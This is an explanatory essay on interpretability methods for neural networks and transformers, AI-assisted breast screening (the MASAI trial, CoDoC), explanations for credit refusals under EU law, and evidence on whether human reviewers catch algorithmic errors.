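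On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct diagram in under two seconds each. The researchers also trained 54 networks on random languages of varying complexity, and for 36 of them the method recovered exactly the intended language.

Balanced brackets were harder because a finite diagram can track nesting only to a fixed depth, so it can't describe the whole language. Each diagram that L* produced was right up to some depth, and each counterexample extended this depth by one level. The final diagram for one network agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by trying random strings instead, the agreement was 87.12%. Near the end, the original search also found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings.

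The email network was trained to recognise simple addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search soon found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" as addresses. Random testing with a limit of 400 seconds found no errors. The extraction failed to describe the network accurately. The last diagram had 134 circles and did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. The counterexamples were still useful, because anyone can see that "25.net" has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people should treat good test scores with extreme caution.

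An advocate of readable models could answer that this task didn't need a network, since the correct rule fits on one line. The researchers could tell that "25.net" was wrong because they knew that rule. Without a written rule, a person would have to judge each counterexample, and it is harder to judge one about seizures than to notice a missing @ sign.

### Programs for parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, which have no running internal state to divide up. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers, each containing attention heads. For each token, a head assigns the tokens it can draw on weights that sum to 1, and these weights determine how much information comes from each.

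In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to write a short Python program for every attention head in four models, 1,664 heads in all. They recorded each head's weights on simple children's stories, gave a summary to another language model, and asked it to write a program that predicts the weights from the text alone. The model could revise the program once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The full set of programs cost about $150. To score a program, they take the smaller of the true and predicted weights at each position, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%.

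When each head was matched with the best program in the library, average overlap was 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, according to the main figures. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Hayes and colleagues give 69% in one place and 61% in another. A head's best program was usually one the language model had written for a different head. The programs were a poor fit for BERT, which reads text in both directions, and in every model a substantial share of heads had less than 60% overlap.

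Overlap does not establish that a program does the head's job, so the researchers also replaced heads with programs in the running models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests held up until 30 to 40% of the heads had been replaced. But the researchers replaced the best-fitting heads first, and many of those just attend to the first token. Deleting the same heads did about as well on the question-answering tests until roughly half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. For these two models, much of the success therefore came from replacing heads that contributed little to the scores.

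A program for an attention head describes which tokens the head attends to, but not what it does with the information. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for features, which are patterns in a head's output that tend to appear with a particular kind of text. One GPT-2 feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Another becomes active at the end of web addresses, unless the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. A person who looked only at examples that activate this feature could easily miss the exception. A third type of rule depends on counting, as with a feature that grows stronger each time "games" appears.

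About a hundred "If … then" rules per feature describe most of the features well, though the fit is poorer in later layers. The test was generous because it compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with passages that did not activate it, and left out the ambiguous ones in between. A hundred rules is also a lot to read for one feature of one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads with many features each.

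Researchers have turned whole networks into readable programs only on a much smaller scale. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting numbers or finding the most frequent letter in a string. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If one of the network's internal steps behaves almost linearly, the researchers can translate the network into RASP exactly, but the translation is enormous. For one model that found the most frequent letter, it was 16,201,616 lines long. They then removed everything that made no real difference to the output, which left three lines that count the letters and pick the most common one.

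The researchers counted an extraction as a success if the program matched the network's complete output on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded for the networks that had learned eight algorithmic tasks well enough to handle strings longer than those in training, and for 9 of the 14 that had done so with formal languages. It failed for every network that could not handle longer strings. The researchers take this as evidence that networks which generalise often do so by running a simple program. It also means the method helps least with the networks that most need explaining. The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though they think parts of one might.

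All these fidelity figures come from samples of text. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead uses a solver, a program that decides whether any input can satisfy a set of conditions. The solver returns either a proof that the rule holds or a counterexample. For an existing circuit, it checks a small network trained to imitate the circuit, so the proof applies to the imitation. One counterexample ruled out only the family of programs in the search, such as counters and small state machines. Engineers can also install a program as the model's actual attention mechanism, so a proof about the program covers the component that runs. This comes close to what Rudin recommends, for one component at a time.

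### Letting people rewrite the rules

A reader who disagrees with an extracted rule usually has no way to act on that. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a tool that lets users change a model by editing its explanation. CoExplain trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a neural network. The user can edit the tree, and the software turns the edited tree back into a network.

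Suppose a user writes "if the living area is at least 2,000 square feet and the quality grade is at least 8, the price is high". Each test becomes a neuron whose output is near 1 if the test is true and near 0 if it is false. To combine two outputs p and q, the network computes max(0, p + q − 1) for "and", which is 1 only when both are 1, and min(1, p + q) for "or". The outputs change smoothly between 0 and 1 to let training move the thresholds, so cases close to a threshold get intermediate values.

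The user can then ask for help. A cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, perhaps moving 2,000 to 2,150. A bolder one retrains the whole network and extracts a new tree, minimising

error on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's answers + λ₂ × edits to the user's tree

Two sliders let the user set λ₁ and λ₂, and so decide how far the machine may depart from the user's version.

The researchers recruited 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, through a university mailing list. The participants worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers divided the data into two parts with different patterns, trained the AI on one, and gave participants a "guideline" rule drawn from the other. One group could only read the AI's tree, one could edit it, and one could edit it with the machine's help. Participants then predicted what the AI would answer.

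| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

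Chen and colleagues interpret the first three rows as showing that participants understood the AI better. Part of the gain, though, arises simply because people can predict what a rule they have written will do. The accuracy figures also depend on which data count as correct. Participants who edited moved the AI towards the guideline they had just received, and its accuracy on the guideline data rose, although the overall test for a difference between the groups on those data was not significant. On the original data, editing alone lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Whether editing repairs or damages the model depends on whether the user's knowledge is right, which the study's design settled in advance.

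In earlier interviews, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". In the main study, users accepted about 90% of the machine's suggestions. Some rejected changes that dropped a feature they cared about, while one accepted a complete restructuring, assuming the machine's version would be better. The study didn't include deliberately bad suggestions to test whether users would catch them, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how well they reviewed the suggestions.

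The trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so a tree can be at most about three points less accurate than its network. This raises Rudin's question again, since one could use the tree instead. Chen and colleagues keep the network because it is easier to retrain, and they say editing would suit readable models too.

To keep the task manageable, the researchers limited the trees to four levels and used only four or five attributes per task. They do not claim that the method extends directly to images, sound or language. As a first step, they sketch a version for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Existing software measures features such as the length of each phase of the heartbeat, and an editable tree uses those measurements to make a diagnosis. If the software measures a heartbeat wrongly, editing the tree cannot correct the measurement.

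## Breast screening: software decides how many doctors look

A rule can direct doctors' attention without making a diagnosis. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software scored X-rays from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the X-rays that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists still decided whom to call back, and the researchers could check those decisions against biopsies and a cancer registry.

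### Two readers for every scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each screening mammogram. In Skåne, where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first one's assessment. The readers can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

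Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. It requires a second reading of every scan, while many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading still misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening and before the next one. When earlier studies re-examined the screening images, 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs.

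### The rule in the Swedish trial

The software was Transpara, a commercial neural network, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of scans received each score. The rule was:

score 10 → two readers

score 1 to 9 → one reader

no score → two readers

The last line covered software failures, which affected 342 women's scans. When the software broke down, a scan got more human attention, not less.

The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to look at the image before switching the marks on. The software added an extra flag to the riskiest 1% of scans, and the radiologists were to recall the women flagged unless the alarm was obviously false.

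Designers often try to keep a machine's opinion from swaying the reader, for example by revealing it only at the consensus meeting. Lång and colleagues wanted some of that influence. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in a group of scans where they knew cancer was rare, and to miss fewer cancers in a group where they knew it was common. By the usual test this is a human in the loop, since no woman was cleared or recalled without a radiologist's decision, but the software decided how many radiologists looked at each scan.

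### What the trial found

The trial randomly assigned which women's scans went through the software. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer was detected at screening, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

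| | Software, then one or two readers | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with seven more false positives. The plausible range for the increase in cancers found is 9% to 51%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

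It is harder to say whether finding them helped the women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have done harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment, a problem called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ (not yet spread into surrounding tissue), and none of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade. Hernström and colleagues think this suggests that the software helped find cancers that matter. Among the invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 found with the software and 67 without it.

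The trial's main test was whether the software group had at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group, a limit the researchers set beforehand. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed narrowly. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the same range also includes an 18% increase. Fewer of the software group's interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts only as description.

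The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with software and 93 without. Screening with software therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Doctors might have found the rest at the next screening, in which case the software led to earlier diagnosis, or some may be overdiagnosis. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because finding a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity. Results from the next round of screening would help. The trial's outcomes did not include deaths.

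All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of X-ray machine and one software product. Evidence from elsewhere points the same way but is weaker. *PRAIM Studie* reports that among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

### Could software clear scans alone?

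Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers found in the software group by score, for the first 80,000 women in the trial.

| Score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Dropping the reader for the lowest scores would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained, but it would also have missed six of the 244 cancers. The number missed could be higher, because those six were found by single readers who knew that the score was low, and the table doesn't show what those readers missed. A reader also has information that the software lacks. Among the women whose scans had a single reader, radiologists recalled 114 because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

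A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some idea of how well software does alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, software by itself found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range from 0.93 to 1.04. But the trial compared different combinations of readers on the same scans, which radiologists also read. Neither Swedish trial tested a service in which nobody looks at the low-scoring scans. Lång and colleagues also point to unsettled legal and ethical questions about software that reads alone.

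### When a model should hand over a case

If software did decide some cases alone, it would need a rule for when to defer to a radiologist. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. Suppose a model scores each scan from 0 (certain there is no cancer) to 1 (certain there is). A clinic might let the model clear scans that score below 0.1, recall patients whose scans score above 0.9, and send the rest to a radiologist.

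This rule takes no account of how good the radiologist is. Learning to defer does, by the comparison that the deferring concept bottleneck model makes for single concepts. If m is the chance that the model is wrong about a case, h the chance that the person is wrong, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units as errors, the model should defer when

m − h > c

In training, nobody knows these chances, so the program learns from past cases whose true answer is known. It looks for the deferral rule that gives the lowest average of

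(1 − r) × M + r × (H + c)

Here r is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, M is 1 if the model got the case wrong, and H is 1 if the person did.

Take three scans, with invented numbers and a cost of 0.05 for the radiologist's time.

| Scan | Model's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Radiologist's advantage | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dense tissue hides the detail | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | No |
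| B: scar from an old operation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| C: clear image | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 | No |

The model is least sure about scan A, so a confidence threshold that allows one deferral would send that scan to the radiologist. Expected errors over the three scans would fall from 0.62 to 0.60, too little to justify the radiologist's time. Deferring scan B instead would lower them to 0.47, because the radiologist recognises the scar on scan B and the model doesn't. On scan A, both are close to guessing. A sensible clinic would follow up scan A with a different kind of image, an option the formula leaves out.

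The formula also treats all mistakes alike. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, so a real system has to weight the two differently, and somebody has to choose the weights.

Which patients the software handles can greatly affect how many cancers are missed. *MAMMO* (2018), an early system, learned which patients to leave to its own classifier. In a test on 1,000 patients, a radiologist reading every case missed 36 cancers. When the system kept 428 patients and passed the other 572 to the radiologist, the total was also 36. When the 428 were chosen at random, it was 63.

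### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they are not allowed to alter, so they cannot retrain it to defer to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small program from Google and DeepMind that adds deferral to such software without changing it. For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the images.

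CoDoC uses these to estimate how accurate the software and the clinicians were at each score. It then computes an "advantage function", which shows where the software was better than the clinicians. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much a gain in sensitivity counts relative to one in specificity. Usually, CoDoC accepts the software's answer at very low and very high scores and defers to the clinicians in between.

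This again resembles a confidence threshold, and with plenty of past cases the two methods gave nearly identical results. They differ when cancers are few, because many pairs of thresholds then fit the past cases equally well and the choice among them is a matter of chance. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single answer. This did better on new patients in the smallest dataset, where it had only 26 cancers to learn from.

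Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British mammograms from 25,856 women. Compared with double reading, it found about as many cancers, raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, and cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. They reported 25% fewer false positives, although the two specificities imply a fall of about 20%.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It improved three of them. The other two were already clearly better than the radiologists, and deferral added nothing. To see whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, but even then it barely improved on those two products. Part of the reason is that CoDoC uses only the score. If scan B above had the same score as a hundred scans without scars, CoDoC would treat them all alike.

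All this evidence comes from historical data, not real clinical settings, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. No radiologist received a case from CoDoC. The simulation used opinions that radiologists had formed while reading an ordinary mix of mostly normal scans, and a radiologist who got only the cases that the software could not settle might read them differently. MASAI's designers counted on an effect of that kind. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow new patients as doctors use the system, still have to confirm the benefit.

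### Why screening does better than the average experiment

In MASAI, software with radiologists did better than two radiologists without it. But MASAI had no group in which software worked alone, so it isn't clearly an exception to the meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to her test. One radiologist with software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while software alone found 0.98 times as many. The plausible ranges overlap, so this is weak support. CoDoC's tuberculosis results fit her pattern better, since combining doctors and software gained nothing where the software was much stronger than the doctors.

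Still, screening differs from a typical experiment in ways that probably help. One is how the work is divided. In the sparrow experiments, a person looked at the model's answer and decided whether to believe it, and many went along with its mistakes. MASAI's software also showed its opinion, but much of its contribution was sorting the scans. The sorting reduced the number of readings, and it worked even if radiologists did not judge the software's advice well. Scaraggi and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which each member of the team gets the subtasks it does best. The extra cancers found are harder to attribute because the trial tested the whole package at once. They could come from the marks, the scores or the closer attention to high-risk scans.

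The measured outcomes differ as well. MASAI counted both the radiologists' readings and the cancers detected. If the software group had only matched the other group's detection rate, the health service would still have considered that a success, because its radiologists would have had more time for other patients. A comparison of accuracy alone would have shown no gain.

Eleven of the sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 screening scans a year, and the group did not defer to the software. They were told to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 189 (39%) of the first 490, of whom 136 had cancer. Most participants in online experiments have no comparable experience to weigh against a machine's answer.

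### Trusting the software too much

Lång and colleagues conclude that the software caused no harmful automation bias, since the share of false positives was the same in both groups. That result only addresses whether readers accept the software's false alarms. Readers could also trust the software too much by relaxing when the score is low, and the cancers they missed would show up later as interval cancers. The interval cancer results are reassuring here too, although they are averages over all scores and all sixteen readers.

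The effect may also change with time. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software and perhaps trusting it more. If so, trust helped, but it would do harm if an update made the software worse and nobody noticed. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance, and say that clinics using such software need a system for monitoring its performance.

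The trial's design also protected the radiologists from losing skill. Before each session a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so about half of their sessions involved no software. Their detection rate in those sessions was 5.0 per 1,000 women, the same as in the region before the trial. This suggests that they kept their skill over the twenty months, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a clinic where radiologists always read with the software.

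Beginners may be affected first. In the software group, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and 92% of scans had a single reader. A newcomer would have had only the score-10 scans to practise on, where one in 14 showed cancer, and would have seen very few ordinary scans. A clinic could send a small random sample of scans, including low-scoring ones, to two radiologists with the software switched off. It would then learn what the software misses and how well its doctors read without it, though this would use up some of the readings the software had saved.

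## Credit refusals and welfare alerts: a person reviews the score

When a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant asks for a person to review the decision, the reviewer may have little more than a score to look at, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the X-ray again. The bank's reviewer can overturn the refusal for a good reason only if he knows which facts produced it and can check them against something other than the score. He also needs the authority to change the result. Welfare offices face the same problem when software scores families by risk and staff decide whom to visit.

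### A refusal worked out by hand

In this invented example, the bank uses a points score, a model that is readable from the start. It approves anyone with at least 2 points.

| Fact | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 2 | 0 |
| No missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| Long residence at one address | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 |

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input facts that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other inputs are. "No steady job and missed payments" is one, because a person with both can collect at most 1 point. Neither fact is enough alone, because someone without a steady job can still reach 2 points with a clean payment record and a long residence, and someone with missed payments can reach 2 with a steady job. Long residence only adds points, so it cannot be part of a sufficient reason for a refusal. This applicant's refusal therefore has only one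 sufficient reason.

A contrastive reason is a smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the model's answer. The applicant has two. A steady job would bring her to 3 points, and a clean payment record would bring her to 2. If the reviewer finds that the missed payment was a phone company's billing error, he can correct the record and the model will approve her. A letter from her landlord would not change her score, which already counts her long residence.

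Other refusals have several sufficient reasons. Suppose an applicant has no job, missed payments and a short residence. The missing job and missed payments are enough for a refusal, and so are the missing job and short residence. Clearing his payment record removes the first reason but leaves him with 1 point, which is still too few. A reviewer who saw only the first reason might correct it, see the model refuse again and conclude that the correction was wrong.

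### Solvers and SHAP scores

Nobody can check every combination of facts by hand once a model has dozens of inputs. A solver, which can prove a rule or find a counterexample, can do the check in stages. The software starts with all the applicant's facts and removes one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether any applicant who shares the remaining facts could get approval. The software puts the fact back only if one could.

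For the woman above, the software might begin by leaving out long residence. No applicant without a job and with missed payments can reach 2 points, so residence stays out. It then leaves out the missed payments, but the solver finds an applicant who would succeed, so they go back in. The same happens when it leaves out her lack of a job. After three solver checks, the reason is that she has no job and has missed payments. The method finds one reason, not necessarily the shortest, and which one it finds can depend on the order in which the software tries the facts.

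SHAP, a widely used method, gives each fact a number instead. It is based on the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the calculation starts from the average answer for all applicants. It then reveals this applicant's facts one by one and records how far each moves the average. Each fact's score is its average effect over every possible order of revealing them.

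If each favourable fact is true of half of all applicants, independently of the others, the model approves 62.5% of applicants. Revealing the long residence raises that to 75%, then revealing the lack of a job lowers it to 50%, and finally revealing the missed payments lowers it to zero. Revealing the facts in the other five orders gives different steps. The first column of numbers below shows the average step for each fact across all six orders. The second shows the same calculation for a lender with mostly student customers, of whom 10% have a steady job, 80% have missed no payments and 20% have a long residence.

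| Fact about this applicant | SHAP score, mixed customers | SHAP score, mostly students |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Missed payments | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| Long residence | +0.08 | +0.30 |

Both columns show the same model and applicant, but at the student lender, the score for her long residence is more than three times the size of the score for her lack of a job. A reviewer who took the size of a score as a measure of importance would look at the wrong fact, because her residence is not part of the sufficient reason, and a steady job alone would have won her the loan.

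Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP on these grounds. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP's method with sufficient reasons, which it calls abductive explanations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that the scores can mislead a human decision-maker. The counterexamples come from truth tables, which list every possible input and so work only for a few features. They prove that the scores can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens in a real credit model.

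SHAP scores measure how far each fact moved this applicant's result away from the average. At a lender where few customers have stayed long at one address, a long residence does set her apart. That information may be useful to an analyst who monitors a model across thousands of applications, but the scores are unreliable for deciding what would have changed the outcome.

Researchers have proposed ways to combine the two methods. One is to score each set of facts 1 if it guarantees the refusal and 0 otherwise, then use Shapley's formula to divide the score among the individual facts. The missing job and the missed payments then get a half each and the residence gets zero, regardless of who the bank's other customers are.

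Scale limits both methods. An exact SHAP calculation works out an average for every subset of the facts, and 20 facts have more than a million subsets. Software therefore usually estimates the scores from samples, or uses shortcuts that exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees. Finding one sufficient reason for 20 facts takes only 20 questions. Answering each one takes a single sum for a points score, but for a large neural network the solver may not finish in any useful time.

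A reason can also be too long to help. A model with several hundred inputs might need a hundred of them to guarantee an answer, and no reviewer would check a hundred facts. Some of those inputs may be there only to rule out applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at one address, because the solver considers such applicants unless someone writes a rule to exclude them. A reason also describes only the model, so a reviewer can learn from it that missed payments led to the refusal, but not whether missed payments should count so heavily.

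### What European law gives the applicant

A reviewer also needs access to the model, which a bank that buys its scores from a credit agency may not have. European courts have had to decide who must explain the decision to the applicant in such cases.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

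The Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scores in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court left it to a German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

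The ruling narrows the loophole that Wilson and colleagues describe, in which a nominal reviewer takes a decision out of Article 22. A clerk's signature does not help the agency if the clerk nearly always follows the score. By the German court's account, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that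 it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The Court suggests something close to a contrastive reason. "With no missed payments on your record, we would have approved you" fits that suggestion, but a list of SHAP scores does not obviously do so. American law differs slightly: *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) reports that lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants which features of the application played the biggest role, and that they typically use interpretable models to do this. At the student lender above, a letter based on SHAP scores would put missed payments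 first and might leave out the job, although the job alone would have been enough.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to do this or who the person is.

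These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, a date that a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* considered practically impossible to meet. An amending law, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, postponed them. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

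The European Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A contract could have justified an automated decision even where a person could have made it instead. In March 2026 EDRi reported that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council settled its position on 21 October. Neither that summary nor the Society's mentions a change to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could start, so the old wording remained in force in November 2026.

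### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The law is based on the assumption that a person with the right information and authority will correct a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines that assumption in 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found little evidence to support any of the three approaches.

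Some of the evidence he cites concerns automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Other people rely on the machine too little. American judges often reject a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises detention rates, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations have not reliably helped, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. Those experiments mostly used highlighted words or lists of weights, so they leave open whether a sufficient reason would do better.

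Guidance from European regulators suggests that staff who agree with an algorithm too often are not really reviewing its output, and the SCHUFA ruling also depends on how closely lenders follow the score. A bank could respond by encouraging its staff to disagree more. If Green is right that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms, applicants would get more human judgment but somewhat less accurate decisions.

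The best evidence against his pessimism comes from a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. Calls with the highest scores for the risk that a child would enter care carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading certain records as zero, which made some of the scores wrong.

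De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Workers used the tool: before the launch they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all calls with the label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Workers departed from wrong scores most clearly when the scores were low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among the investigated calls, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored ones and 15% of the others.

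The errors in the scores were often small, and workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. More than half of the families who got the mandatory label by mistake still got an investigation, although some of the calls about them may have justified one anyway. The comparison also uses the recalculated score as the correct one, though it is itself a prediction.

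De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the office explain the result. Workers could still hear the allegation and open the original records, which had the correct figures where the tool had read zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who start work after its introduction may not have that skill, a concern also raised about new radiologists in Swedish screening.

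*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a score helps professionals, in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. The tool could not process the new allegation, but one team member read out the full account of the call before another looked up the score.

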